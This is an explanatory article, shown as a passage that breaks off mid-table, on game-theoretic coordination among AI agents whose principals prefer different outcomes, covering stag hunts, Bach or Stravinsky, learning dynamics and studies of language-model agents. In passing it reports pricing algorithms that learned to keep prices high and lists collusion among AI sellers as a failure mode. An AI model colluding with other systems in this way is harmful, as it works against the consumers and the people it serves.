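# Coordination among many AI agents that prefer different outcomes: what game theory predicts and what designers can do

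## Games with several stable outcomes and disagreement over which is best

A coordination problem arises when several decision-makers each do best by fitting their actions to what the others do, and more than one combination of actions would work. Drivers can keep to the right, as in the United States, or to the left, as in Japan, as long as everyone on the road follows the same rule. The problem gets harder when the parties prefer different outcomes. For example, two companies may both want a common data format, but each may want it to be its own.

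AI agents now face problems of this kind. An agent here is an AI system that chooses actions, usually on behalf of a person or organisation, called its principal. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) described groups of agents that were already trading million-dollar assets and recommending actions to commanders in battle. They also warned that aligning each agent with its own principal does not prevent conflict if the principals' interests diverge.

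Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, has a few standard examples of such situations. Most research on coordination among AI agents builds on them.

### Payoffs and equilibrium

A game consists of players, the actions open to each of them, and each player's ranking of the possible combinations of actions. Payoffs are numbers that express the ranking, with higher numbers for outcomes the player likes better. The best-known example is the prisoner's dilemma. Osborne and Rubinstein (2023), in *Models in Microeconomic Theory*, give it these payoffs, with the row player's number first in each cell:

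| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 6, 6 | 0, 7 |
| Defect | 7, 0 | 1, 1 |

The row player gets one more by defecting, whatever the column player does (7 instead of 6, or 1 instead of 0), and the same is true for the column player. So both defect, and each gets 1. Mutual defection is the game's only Nash equilibrium, meaning the only combination of actions from which no player gains by changing their own action alone. The definition does not specify how the players reach the equilibrium.

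An equilibrium may also be bad for the players. An outcome is Pareto-optimal if no other outcome would make one player better off without making another worse off. Mutual defection in the prisoner's dilemma is an equilibrium but is not Pareto-optimal, because both players would prefer mutual cooperation.

The prisoner's dilemma dominates discussion of cooperation, but it is misleading here because nobody in it disputes what cooperating would mean. Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021) point out in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* that research on cooperation among learning agents has mostly used games where the cooperative outcome is undisputed. In such games, two designers who both want cooperative agents will aim for the same outcome without consulting each other, and the obstacle is the temptation to defect. In the games that follow, an agent that abandons an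 agreed equilibrium makes itself worse off, so the main difficulty is getting the agents to the same equilibrium in the first place.

### Four games with more than one equilibrium

In pure coordination the players want to match and do not care on what:

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| B | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

Both ways of matching are equilibria, and anything that makes one option stand out will help the players choose the same one. In Osborne and Rubinstein's example, two people who want to meet at a stadium with several gates can do so if one gate is the obvious meeting place.

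The stag hunt takes its name from a story of Rousseau's about hunters who must all stay at their posts to catch a deer, while each could slip away and catch a hare alone. Skyrms (2001), in *The Stag Hunt*, puts the value of a shared stag at 4 for each hunter, a hare at 3, and a lone attempt on the stag at nothing:

| | Stag | Hare |
|---|---|---|
| Stag | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| Hare | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

Both hunting stag and both hunting hare are equilibria. The stag equilibrium is payoff-dominant, which means it gives every player a higher payoff than the hare equilibrium. The hare equilibrium is risk-dominant, which means hunting hare is the safer choice for a player who is unsure what the other will do. A hunter who thinks the other is equally likely to hunt either animal expects a payoff of 2 from hunting stag and 3 from hunting hare. Hunting stag has the higher expected payoff only if the hunter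 believes the other will hunt stag with a probability above three in four.

The payoff-dominant equilibrium can also be the risk-dominant one. In an example from Osborne's *Strategic and extensive games* (2005), each player gets 1 if both choose the first option, 2 if both choose the second, and nothing if their choices differ. Coordinating on the second option is both better and safer. When the two properties conflict, as in the stag hunt, the obstacle is a lack of trust, since every hunter agrees that the stag would be best.

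Disagreement enters with Bach or Stravinsky, which many authors call Battle of the Sexes. Two people want to go to a concert together. The row player would rather hear Bach and the column player would rather hear Stravinsky, but each prefers company at the wrong concert to sitting alone at the right one:

| | Bach | Stravinsky |
|---|---|---|
| Bach | 3, 2 | 0, 0 |
| Stravinsky | 0, 0 | 2, 3 |

Both matched outcomes are Pareto-optimal equilibria, so neither stability nor Pareto optimality distinguishes between them. Payoff dominance doesn't either, because no equilibrium is better for everyone. This is about the smallest example of what Stastny and colleagues call a "bargaining problem", which is any game with several Pareto-optimal equilibria over which the principals have conflicting preferences.

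In anti-coordination, players do well only if they choose different actions. CORE Econ's *Coordination games and conflicts of interest*, part of an economics textbook, has two farmers, Anil and Bala, who flood the market if they grow the same crop. Anil's land suits cassava and Bala's suits rice:

| | Bala: rice | Bala: cassava |
|---|---|---|
| Anil: rice | 2, 3 | 4, 4 |
| Anil: cassava | 6, 6 | 3, 2 |

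Each farmer's best reply is to grow whatever the neighbour does not. That yields two equilibria, one of which is better for both.

The farmers agree about which division of labour is best, but anti-coordination often comes with a quarrel over who gets the better role. In fact Bach or Stravinsky is such a game in disguise. Osborne and Rubinstein relabel the actions as going to one's own favourite concert or going to the other's. With the payoffs above, and "insist" and "yield" as the labels, the table becomes:

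| | Insist | Yield |
|---|---|---|
| Insist | 0, 0 | 3, 2 |
| Yield | 2, 3 | 0, 0 |

The situation is the same, but the players must now choose different actions to coordinate, and their positions are interchangeable. This matters especially for AI agents because two copies of one model that reason identically and choose without randomness will both insist or both yield, and either way they fail to coordinate.

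### Bach or Stravinsky worked through

If the players cannot talk and have no custom to follow, each may choose an action at random, with probabilities they set themselves (a mixed strategy). In a mixed equilibrium, no player gains by being the only one to change their probabilities. A player will randomise between two actions only if both give the same expected payoff, so we can find the equilibrium by setting those payoffs equal.

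Let q be the probability that the column player goes to Bach. The row player's expected payoff is 3q from Bach and 2(1 − q) from Stravinsky, and these are equal when q = 2/5. By the same reasoning, the row player goes to Bach with probability 3/5. Each player therefore goes to their preferred concert with probability 3/5.

Both players insist 36% of the time (3/5 × 3/5) and both yield 16% of the time (2/5 × 2/5), so they miss each other 52% of the time. Each player's expected payoff is 3 × 2/5, or 1.2. If one player gave way while the other insisted, the first would receive 2 and the second 3. The one equilibrium that treats the players alike therefore leaves both worse off than the less favoured player in either unequal equilibrium. Giving way helps when the other player expects it, but a player who decides to do so without the partner knowing still expects only 1.2, because a partner who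 is still randomising goes to the partner's preferred concert only three times in five.

Stronger disagreement makes the two players less likely to match in the mixed-strategy equilibrium. Suppose a match on a player's favourite option is worth a to that player, a match on the other option is worth b, and a mismatch is worth nothing. Each player then chooses their favourite with probability a/(a + b), and they match with probability 2ab/(a + b)². Each player's expected payoff is ab/(a + b), which is always less than b. When a is 10 and b is 1, they match about one time in six.

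Osborne notes that the mixed equilibrium has a weakness as a forecast, because a player who is indifferent between two actions has no positive reason to choose them in exactly the equilibrium proportions. He also reports an answer from the economist John Harsanyi. If each player's payoffs vary slightly in ways the other cannot see, each typically has a definite best action on any given occasion and does not need to randomize deliberately. As the variations shrink, the resulting pattern of choices comes close to the mixed equilibrium.

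In the symmetric game, players who can both see the same coin toss can easily settle the disagreement by choosing Bach on heads and Stravinsky on tails. Fairness gives less guidance when the payoffs are lopsided. If the players get 4 and 1 from Bach but 2 and 2 from Stravinsky, Bach gives the larger total while Stravinsky gives the more equal split.

Torges argues in *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict* that even very intelligent agents might fail to coordinate. The players need to choose the same equilibrium, but both equilibria are reasonable, and better reasoning would not reveal any fact about the game that settles the choice. The argument is strongest when the agents choose simultaneously. Torges grants that if one agent visibly moves first, the other gains nothing by choosing a different equilibrium.

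### From two players to many

Osborne explains equilibrium by imagining a large pool of individuals for each role in the game. Each period, individuals play partners drawn at random from the pools, so nobody meets the same opponent often enough to plan around meeting them again. A Nash equilibrium is then a steady state in which everyone knows from experience how people in the other role behave, and nobody has reason to change their own behaviour. On this reading, no individual has to randomise in the mixed equilibrium, because three-fifths of each pool always insist and two-fifths always yield.

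A convention is an equilibrium that members of a population follow because they expect one another to follow it. Osborne and Rubinstein's example for the game Bach or Stravinsky is "the younger player yields to the older." AI systems can literally form a large population because, as Hammond and colleagues note, developers can copy one trained system into millions of instances.

Mismatches can persist in a large population, whereas in a two-player game either player would gain by switching. Suppose half the agents prefer Bach and half prefer Stravinsky, they meet in random pairs, and each must choose one action for all encounters. A match is worth 3 to an agent on its preferred option and 2 on the other, and a mismatch is worth 0. If every agent follows its own taste, each matches half the time and averages 1.5. An agent that switched would still match half the time, but on its less preferred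 option, so it would average 1. No agent therefore switches, even though every agent would average at least 2 if all chose the same option.

Trust is also harder to sustain in large groups. Skyrms quotes David Hume's remark that two neighbours can agree to drain a meadow but a thousand people cannot. If a stag hunt fails whenever one hunter deserts, each hunter must be confident that all the others will stay. With the payoffs above, if each hunter independently has a 90% chance of staying, the chance that two companions both stay is 81%, and hunting the stag is still worth the risk. With three companions, the chance that all stay drops to 73%, below the three-in-four threshold, so a careful hunter goes after the hare.

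### Three ways to fail

Stastny and colleagues describe companies that separately train AI systems to negotiate for them and then deploy those systems without having agreed on how they should bargain. A similar problem can arise in shared technical work. CORE Econ gives the example of two software engineers on a joint project, one of whom earns more if they both write it in Java and the other if they both write it in C++. If both use Java, the first earns 4 and the second 3. If both use C++, the first earns 3 and the second 6. If each uses the language she is better at, they earn 2 each. Two firms' coding agents could easily face the same payoffs.

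The most obvious failure is that the agents reach no agreement. *GT-HarmBench* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 language models on realistic high-stakes scenarios, each built around a standard game. It gives standard-setting as the real-world counterpart of both pure coordination and Bach or Stravinsky. Each model played both sides, which could not communicate. The two sides matched in 80% of pure coordination scenarios and 47% of Bach or Stravinsky scenarios, compared with the 50% that coin tosses would have produced in the latter. Match rates in Bach or Stravinsky ranged from 23% for GPT-5 Nano to 68% for Claude 4.5 Opus, and developers have since released stronger models.

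The 80% somewhat overstates the models' ability. They tended to pick whichever option came first in the list, and shuffling the order lowered their scores by about 10 percentage points in a version of the test with explicit payoffs. Pairing different models lowered scores by a further 6 points on average across all the games.

Agents can also coordinate on an outcome that is worse for everyone than another they could have coordinated on. The standard example is both players hunting hare in the stag hunt. CORE Econ's example of two farmers shows how history can lead to such an outcome. Bala's father was good at growing cassava, so the land stayed under cassava. Anil therefore grows rice, and now neither farmer can gain by changing crops alone. This failure cannot happen in Bach or Stravinsky with only two options, because both matched outcomes are Pareto-optimal, but it can if there is a third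 concert where meeting gives each player a payoff of 1. The failure is easy to overlook because a bad convention looks like successful coordination from the outside.

The remaining failure is a wasteful struggle over whose option wins. CORE Econ mentions the "format wars" between Blu-ray and HD-DVD. Osborne and Rubinstein model such contests as a war of attrition: two players want a prize worth 1, each period of fighting reduces each player's payoff by c, and the fight ends when one gives up. In some equilibria, one player gives up at once and the other takes the prize with little fighting. In another, both players follow the same strategy of giving up with probability c in each period while the fight lasts. Every quitting time is then equally good, and quitting at the start gives a payoff of zero, so each player's expected payoff is zero and the fighting uses up, on average, the whole value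 of the prize.

Holding out can still be rational for each side. Torges observes that in repeated play an agent may give up coordination now to change its counterpart's behavior later. In the 3, 2 game, an agent that holds out for one round loses 2, but if the other then gives in, it gains 1 in every later round and recovers the loss after two. Both agents can reason this way, so both may hold out.

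Hammond and colleagues classify failures by the agents' goals. Miscoordination is a failure to cooperate among agents with the same goal, such as a failure in a pure coordination game. Conflict is a failure to cooperate among agents with different goals. Collusion is unwanted cooperation, for instance among sellers who should be competing.

Bach or Stravinsky has features of both miscoordination and conflict. A missed meeting is conflict by definition, because the players prefer different outcomes. But neither player gains from the miss or has betrayed the other. It happens much as in miscoordination, because two sensible plans are incompatible. The usual remedies are poorly suited to this game. Sharing plans is enough when agents have the same goals, but here "I am going to Bach" both informs the other player and pushes for the outcome the speaker prefers. Punishing defectors helps in a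 prisoner's dilemma, but when two agents have each insisted on a reasonable equilibrium, they would first have to agree on which of them defected.

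## How learning leads agents to one outcome rather than another

The definition of a Nash equilibrium doesn't specify how players reach one. Agents that don't know in advance what the others will do have to choose their actions based on experience, and the procedure they use to do this is called a learning rule. When a game has several equilibria, the learning rule and the starting point largely determine which one the agents reach.

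A stag hunt with slightly different payoffs from the earlier one makes this easy to follow. Two hunters who both chase hares now get in each other's way, so each gets 2 instead of 3:

| | Stag | Hare |
|---|---|---|
| Stag | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| Hare | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

If a share p of the other hunters hunt stag, hunting stag has an expected payoff of 4p and hunting hare has 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p. Stag is better only when p is above two-thirds. The payoff-dominant equilibrium is for everyone to hunt stag, but the risk-dominant one is for everyone to hunt hare, because a hunter who thinks the others are equally likely to choose either expects 2 from stag and 2.5 from hare.

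### Best replies to past play

Fictitious play is the oldest learning rule in game theory. In each round, an agent treats the frequencies of the other agent's actions so far as the probabilities of its next action, and plays the best reply. In the stag hunt, two agents who follow this rule and both start out believing that the other hunts stag more than two-thirds of the time will hunt stag forever, because each round confirms their beliefs. If both start below two-thirds, they will hunt hare forever. Game theorists call the set of starting points that lead to an equilibrium its basin of attraction, and here the worse equilibrium, in which both hunt hare, has the larger basin.

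Fictitious play can also fail in a way that doesn't show in how often each action is played. In the insist-or-yield version of Bach or Stravinsky, a player that insists gets 3 and a player that yields gets 2 if they choose opposite actions, and both get 0 otherwise. A player using fictitious play insists if the other has insisted in less than 3/5 of past rounds and yields if the share is higher, because the two actions have the same expected payoff at 3/5.

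Suppose two such learners start with the same belief, f = 1/2, which counts as much as one observed round. Both insist in the first round, so f rises to 3/4 for each of them. Both then yield, and f falls back to 1/2. Each learner's first ten choices are insist, yield, insist, yield, insist, insist, yield, insist, yield, insist. Because they always make the same choice, they fail to coordinate in every round and earn nothing.

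Yet each has insisted in exactly six rounds out of ten, and the share converges to 3/5. That is the frequency in the game's mixed equilibrium, where each player's expected payoff would be 1.2 per round. The learners have not reached that equilibrium, even though their frequencies match it, because it requires the two players to randomise independently and these two always insist in the same rounds.

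Different starting beliefs can prevent this. If one learner starts with f below 3/5 and its partner starts above, the first insists, the second yields, and each sees what it expected. They then coordinate forever, and their initial beliefs determine who gets 3 and who gets 2. Copies of one model with the same history don't have this difference in beliefs.

Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, summarizes what has been proved about fictitious play. Beliefs converge to the set of Nash equilibria in two-player games where one side's gain is the other's loss, and in potential games, where a single score rises whenever any player improves its own payoff. In other games they may cycle. Bach or Stravinsky is a potential game, so the beliefs of the two learners who never meet converge to an equilibrium even though the learners earn nothing.

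In a large population, the spread of beliefs can matter as much as the average. Hu, Soh and Piliouras (2023), in *Heterogeneous Beliefs and Multi-Population Learning in Network Games*, simulated a stag hunt with a smoothed form of fictitious play, in which agents usually choose the action that looks better. In every run, agents initially expected, on average, that 30% of the others would hunt stag. They ended up hunting hare when their initial beliefs were similar, but stag when those beliefs varied widely. When the average expectation is low, an unusually optimistic agent hunts stag much more often than the average agent, while an unusually pessimistic one can hunt it only slightly less. A wide spread therefore increases the stag hunting that everyone observes.

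This cannot bring every population to the better outcome. In the stag hunt above, suppose agents play exact best replies and on average expect 30% of the population to hunt stag. At most 45% of them can then hold expectations above the two-thirds threshold for hunting stag themselves (0.45 × 2/3 = 0.3). Everyone sees at most 45% hunting stag, so the optimists lose confidence and all end up hunting hare.

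### Copying whoever does well

Agents can also learn by imitation. The standard model is the replicator dynamics, in which an action spreads at a rate proportional to how far its payoff exceeds the population average. If a share x of the population hunts stag, that share changes at the rate x(1 − x)(3x − 2), so it shrinks when it is below two-thirds and grows when it is above. When half the population hunts stag, stag hunters average 2 and hare hunters average 2.5. Imitators therefore switch to hare, even though everyone would get 4 if they all hunted stag. The threshold is the same as in fictitious play, although imitators make no forecasts and don't need to know the payoffs in advance.

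Some reinforcement learners, which learn from rewards by trial and error, behave almost exactly as the replicator dynamics describe. Garrido-Merchán cites a theorem by Börgers and Sarin about a learner that, after taking an action, becomes more likely to repeat it in proportion to the payoff received. As the learning steps become very small, the learner's behaviour over any fixed period approaches the replicator dynamics.

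In the stag hunt, imitation pushes a mixed population towards one convention or the other, but in anti-coordination it keeps the population in a wasteful mixture. If 80% of the population insists, agents who insist get 0.6 on average and those who yield get 1.6, so yielding spreads. If 40% insists, agents who insist get 1.8 and those who yield get 0.8, so insisting spreads. The population settles where 60% insists, which is again the mixed equilibrium.

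### Low regret and what it guarantees

Many learning algorithms are designed to keep regret low. External regret is the difference between what an agent earned and what it would have earned by playing the best single action throughout, with the other players' moves unchanged. The two learners who never met have high external regret, because each earned nothing when it could have averaged 1.2 by always insisting or always yielding. An algorithm with low external regret therefore cannot stay in that pattern.

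The multiplicative weights algorithm chooses each action with a probability that grows exponentially with the payoff that action would have earned so far. Its regret per round shrinks towards zero as one over the square root of the number of rounds.

Swap regret, a stricter measure than external regret, compares what the agent earned with what it would have earned under the best consistent substitution, such as playing rock wherever it had played scissors. If all agents have low external regret, their average play approaches the set of coarse correlated equilibria, and if all have low swap regret, it approaches the smaller set of correlated equilibria (summarised in Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2025, *Swap Regret and Correlated Equilibria Beyond Normal-Form Games*).

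Suppose someone picks a past round at random and privately tells each player which action it took in that round. In a correlated equilibrium, no player could then gain by switching to another action. In a coarse correlated equilibrium, a player might gain by switching after hearing its action, but could not gain by committing to one fixed action beforehand.

Neither guarantee determines which equilibrium the agents will reach or how good it will be. In the stag hunt, both sets include always hunting stag, always hunting hare, and any division of the rounds between the two, so the average payoff could be anything from 2 to 4. In Bach or Stravinsky, both sets include always Bach, always Stravinsky, alternation, and the mixed equilibrium. Low regret guarantees each player at least about 1.2 per round in the long run, but it doesn't determine whether a player gets 1.2, 2 or 3.

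Arunachaleswaran and colleagues note that a strategic opponent can manipulate common algorithms with low external regret, including multiplicative weights. Low swap regret prevents this only in the sense that the opponent can do no better than commit to a strategy and let the learner best-reply to it. In Bach or Stravinsky, an opponent that always insists on its preferred outcome still gets 3 once the learner has learned to yield. The learner gets 2 and has no regret, because insisting would have earned it nothing.

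The guarantees also describe average play, which can differ greatly from what the agents do at any given time. When Garrido-Merchán ran multiplicative weights against itself in rock-paper-scissors, one player's probability of choosing rock drifted from 40% to 14% over 2,000 steps instead of settling at a third.

### What rare mistakes do in the long run

Under fictitious play or imitation, a population that reaches a convention stays there. Two models published in 1993 add occasional mistakes, so that no convention is permanent. In *Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games*, Kandori, Mailath and Rob studied a finite population whose members move towards the best reply to current play and sometimes switch at random. In *The Evolution of Conventions*, Young studied agents that choose a best reply to a sample of recent play and sometimes err.

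If 30 agents in the stag hunt above all hunt hare, a few who try stag by mistake will do badly and go back to hare. Stag becomes the better choice for the rest only when about 20 agents try it at the same time. If all 30 hunt stag, it takes only about 10 simultaneous mistakes to make hare the better choice.

If each agent errs independently with a small probability ε, the chance of the 10 simultaneous mistakes needed to move the population from stag to hare is roughly proportional to ε¹⁰. The chance of the 20 needed to move it back is roughly proportional to ε²⁰. As mistakes become rarer, the move to hare becomes increasingly likely relative to the move back, and in the limit the population spends practically all its time hunting hare. Game theorists call an outcome stochastically stable if the share of time the population spends there does not shrink to zero as ε does.

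Both papers found that in games like this one, with two actions and two conventions, the stochastically stable outcome is the risk-dominant equilibrium. An action is risk-dominant if it is the best reply when half the others choose each action. More than half the population must therefore switch to dislodge the risk-dominant convention, while less than half is enough to dislodge the other. This holds even though all agents would earn twice as much from hunting stag.

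Garrido-Merchán calculated the effect for two hunters who take turns revising their choices and favour the better action more strongly as randomness decreases. His payoffs differ from those above, but the gains from switching are the same, so the results carry over. With a lot of randomness, both hunted stag 26% of the time and both hunted hare 43% of the time. With less randomness, the figures were 12% and 85%, and with very little, both hunted hare more than 99.99% of the time. He concludes that independent learners that keep exploring would need something that favours the better equilibrium, such as optimistic starting estimates, and that more data or a larger network would not help.

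The same reasoning doesn't select an equilibrium in Bach or Stravinsky. Risk dominance compares the two equilibria by multiplying together, for each one, the amounts the two players would lose by deviating alone. The product is 3 × 2 for Bach and 2 × 3 for Stravinsky, so neither convention is harder to displace. Mistakes may move a population from one convention to the other, but they don't favour either.

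An obvious objection to the theory is that the long run may never arrive. Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026), in *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, point out that under some dynamics the time needed grows exponentially with the size of the population. Suppose every agent best-replies to the previous round except when it errs, and that the thresholds are exactly one-third and two-thirds of the population. The average waits are then:

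| Agents | Chance of a mistake | Rounds before leaving "all stag" | Rounds before leaving "all hare" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 10% | 9 | 790 |
| 30 | 10% | 2,200 | 9 trillion |
| 30 | 1% | 4 trillion | about 4 × 10³² |

At one round per second, 4 trillion rounds would take over 120,000 years. The theory is therefore most useful for small groups and error-prone agents. In a large population of careful agents, the outcome depends much more on where they start.

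The prediction also depends on an assumption about error rates that the payoffs alone do not justify. Suppose stag hunters are more careful because they have more to lose, and err with probability ε³ instead of ε. The probability of leaving "all stag" is then around ε³⁰, compared with ε²⁰ for leaving "all hare", so the long-run prediction changes from hare to stag.

AI agents may also violate the assumption that mistakes are independent. If 25 of the 30 agents are copies of one model, a single faulty update can cause all 25 to make the same mistake at once. The number of mistakes needed to leave a convention is then a poor measure of its stability.

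### A run on a fund

*Ex Machina* (Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2026) tests which equilibrium AI agents choose when a financial run and no run are both stable. The simulated mutual fund has 50 investors, 30 of whom decide whether to redeem their shares now or stay. Redeeming pays 1. To pay those who redeem, the fund must sell assets at a loss, so staying becomes less attractive as more investors leave. If W investors redeem, each investor who stays receives 2θ × (50 − 1.25W)/(50 − W), where θ measures the strength of the fund's investments.

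Redeeming is always better when θ is below 0.5, and staying is always better when θ is above about 0.77. In between, both "all redeem" and "all stay" are equilibria. For example, when θ is 0.55, an investor who stays gets 1.10 if everyone else stays but only 0.72 if the other 29 redeem.

One group of investors used Q-learning, a trial-and-error method. Each agent estimates what each action pays in each situation, usually takes the action with the higher estimate, and sometimes picks one at random. The researchers trained 30 such investors together for 500,000 episodes and repeated the process 25 times. The investors consistently learned to all redeem when θ was below about 0.56 and all stay when it was above. At that threshold, an investor would be indifferent between redeeming and staying if each of the others were equally likely to do either, so the learners had reached the risk-dominant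 equilibrium.

This agrees with the 1993 prediction, but probably for a different reason. The investors explored constantly at first and hardly at all by the end. They therefore formed their early estimates while the others were choosing almost at random, which is close to the fifty-fifty split that risk dominance assumes. In most of the range with two equilibria, the risk-dominant choice was to stay, which was also better for everyone.

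The language-model investors were 30 separate instances of DeepSeek's R1-0528, each of which read a description of the game and decided once. The researchers repeated this three times. The instances agreed when one action was always better, but split when both outcomes were equilibria, although they had all received the same prompt. According to their written reasoning, instances stayed when they expected the others to settle on the efficient outcome, and redeemed when they expected caution, considered both actions equally likely, or planned for the worst case.

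Giving the instances less information made their reasoning more alike. When each received only a noisy private signal of θ, all 30 assumed that the others would redeem if their signals fell below some cutoff. In one trial, 14 stayed and 16 redeemed, but the split came from differences in their signals.

Q-learning did badly when staying carried a risk of default. Staying now paid either the full return or nothing, with the same average as before. In theory, this should not affect agents that care only about average returns. The language models did behave almost as before, but the Q-learners redeemed even at values of θ where staying was always better. Each default lowered an investor's estimate of the return from staying, and an investor that had switched to redeeming rarely discovered that its estimate was too low. At a θ of 0.8, the investors first learned to stay, but those with higher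 learning rates later drifted back to redeeming, even though that outcome was not an equilibrium.

The split among the language models may not hold for other models or prompts. There were fewer redemptions when the prompt did not mention a fund. In a preliminary draft of the study, Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues (2025) used OpenAI's 4o-mini and o3-mini, which mostly switched near the risk-dominant threshold when the fund could sell its assets at little cost. All these models are now old. The main comparison is also uneven, because the Q-learners had hundreds of thousands of rounds to adjust to one another and the DeepSeek instances had none.

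### Hundreds of agents and users who copy success

Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested imitation on a larger scale in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*. Their games are social dilemmas, in which individuals can gain at the group's expense, so the results bear only indirectly on choosing between equilibria. In one game, players contribute to a public good. In another, they avert a disaster if at least half of them contribute. In the third, they harvest a shared resource that can run out.

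Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini each wrote strategies for these games and turned them into code. Half the prompts asked for a selfish strategy and half for one that served the group. The researchers then simulated 512 users, each with a model and an attitude (selfish or collective). The users' agents played 20-round games in groups of 4 or 64. After each generation, every user looked at one other user chosen at random and was more likely to copy that user's model and attitude if the other had earned more. Each simulation lasted 2,000 generations, and the researchers ran 100 for each game and group size. The figures below are averages over the last 100 generations, with welfare scaled from 0% for the worst possible total payoff to 100% for the best:

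| Game | Welfare, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 64 | Collective users, groups of 4 | Collective users, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public good | 65% | 4% | 40% | 11% |
| Averting a disaster | 57% | 23% | 18% | 9% |
| Shared resource | 91% | 15% | 56% | 19% |

Willis and colleagues suggest that small groups do better partly because some happen to contain only collective users. Those groups earn a lot, and others copy them. A group of 64 almost always includes selfish users, who earn more than the collective users in the same group.

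However, group size also changed the incentives. In the public-good game, a contribution costs 1 and returns 2 divided by the group size, so a contributor gets back 0.5 in a group of 4 but only 0.03 in a group of 64. The experiment cannot separate the effect of this weaker incentive from the effect of having fewer all-collective groups. The results also varied with how strongly users favoured successful peers, but larger groups were still more likely to have poor outcomes.

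The disaster game comes closest to a choice between equilibria. In a single round with four players, two contributors are enough to avert the disaster. The contributors then get 2 each and the other two get 3 each. If nobody contributes, everyone gets 1. In both cases, nobody gains by switching alone. All four prefer the outcome with two contributors, but each would rather be one of the two who don't contribute. In groups of 64, imitation left welfare at 23%. Users copied whatever had earned more than its neighbours, which didn't settle who should contribute.

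### When a new agent changes the equilibrium

Trivedi and colleagues argue that deploying a powerful AI system is an intervention in equilibrium selection. Developers usually train a system as if the world around it were fixed, but once deployed, the system changes what other people and systems see and which actions benefit them, so they adapt. Their adaptation can move a society from one basin of attraction to another, even if the system does exactly what its principal wants. Trivedi and colleagues define the equilibrium selection risk of a deployment as the welfare of the old equilibrium minus that of the new one.

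The stag hunt shows how this could happen. Suppose 30 agents all hunt stag, and a company replaces 12 of them with agents trained on records from a place where only half the hunters went for the stag. Given those records, hunting hare is the better choice. Once the new agents arrive, only 18 of the 30 hunt stag, which is below the two-thirds needed to make hunting stag worthwhile, so the others switch to hare as well. Everyone's payoff falls from 4 to 2, so the equilibrium selection risk is 2 per agent.

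The example supports the argument about training for a fixed world, but it does not show that the optimiser's strength causes the problem. A single new agent that kept learning after deployment would find that hunting stag yields 4 and would hunt stag too.

Greater capability can also do harm by making a good convention more fragile, even while everyone still follows it. Suppose better technology raises the payoff of hunting hare beside a stag hunter from 3 to 3.5. Hunting stag together is still an equilibrium, but stag is now the better choice only when more than 80% of the population hunts it, up from two-thirds. About 6 simultaneous mistakes would then be enough to end the convention, compared with 10 before.

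Deploying new agents can also improve the outcome. If all 30 agents were hunting hare, replacing 22 of them with agents committed to stag would make stag the better choice for the remaining 8. Trivedi and colleagues make a good case that deployment can change the equilibrium, but whether it makes the outcome worse depends on the game and on what the new agents do.

The paper also argues that aggressive optimisation tends to undermine itself, because others adapt and the patterns it exploits disappear. The formal result assumes that these adaptations harm the optimising system, which is plausible for a trading strategy that rivals can learn to counter. The assumption fails in Bach or Stravinsky, where an agent that reliably insists on its preferred outcome teaches the others to yield, which raises its own payoff to 3.

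Trivedi and colleagues consider the objection that competition will weed out uncooperative systems. They reply that selection favours cooperation only under certain conditions, such as repeated dealings with partners who can recognise one another. The results from Willis and colleagues fit that reply, since their agents were anonymous and welfare collapsed in large groups. But neither that study nor the fund experiment added a strong optimiser to a population that had already settled on a convention. Trivedi and colleagues also cite the stock market's Flash Crash and pricing algorithms that learned to keep prices high. Both show that interacting algorithms can produce bad results, but showing a change of equilibrium would also require evidence that the earlier outcome was stable and that the new one would last.

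## Populations whose members prefer different conventions

In a stag hunt, a population can get stuck on the worse of two conventions, but its members agree on which one is worse. When members prefer different conventions, the population can also get stuck with no shared convention.

### When everyone plays their own favourite

In the large population described earlier, agents meet in random pairs, and each agent must stick to one option, A or B, in all its encounters. An agent gets 3 from a match on its favourite option and 2 from a match on the other.

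As in the two-player game, an agent does better with its favourite when the chance of meeting a partner who plays it is above 2/5. The best choices are therefore:

| Share of others playing A | Best for agents that prefer A | Best for agents that prefer B |
|---|---|---|
| Below 40% | B | B |
| 40% to 60% | A | B |
| Above 60% | A | A |

If everyone plays their own favourite, the share playing convention A equals the share that prefers it. When that share is between 40% and 60%, every agent's favourite is also its best choice, so the split persists. Outside that range, the smaller group does better by switching to the larger group's convention, and the population ends up with one convention.

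An even split again gives every agent an average of 1.5. If 60% prefer A, those agents average 1.8 and the rest average 1.2. Throughout the band, every agent averages less than the 2 it would get if everyone followed the convention it likes less.

Masuda (2013), in *Evolution via imitation among like-minded individuals*, derives the corresponding conditions for agents that learn by imitation. His agents copy only successful agents who share their tastes, because the payoffs of agents with different tastes are a poor guide to what they would gain themselves. He shows that even a slight difference in tastes can leave the two groups on opposite options. For example, if matching were worth 2.1 on an agent's preferred option and 2 on the other, the split would sustain itself as long as each group made up at least 48.8% of the population.

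Agents can easily fall into the trap, because an agent that knows nothing about the others will naturally start with its favourite. Relatively few agents need to switch to get the population out. In an evenly divided population of 1,000, about 100 of the 500 agents that prefer A would have to switch to B. For each of the remaining 400, fewer than 40% of the other agents would then be playing A, so it would do better to switch as well.

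However, nobody gains by switching first, and each group would prefer that the other switched, since its members would then get 3 instead of 2. Designers could add a committed minority of agents that switch early, or fine agents for using one of the options.

The trap also depends on agents using the same option with everybody. If they could tell what a partner preferred, pairs with the same preference would use their favourite, and only mixed pairs would need a convention. Suppose mixed pairs used A. Agents that prefer A would always play A and get 3, so only agents that prefer B would need to recognise their partners. Those agents would get 3 half the time and 2 otherwise, averaging 2.5 per encounter, which is 0.5 more than they would get by always playing A. The two groups would still have to settle whose option mixed pairs use.

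### Group size, strength of preference and speed

Now let a match be worth a on an agent's favourite and b on the other option. Each group holds out as long as it makes up at least b/(a + b) of the population. Stronger preferences therefore let smaller groups hold out, but they also make the split less costly:

| Favourite, other | Smallest group that holds out | Average in an even split | Average under the less-liked convention | Population average under either convention |
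|---|---|---|---|---|
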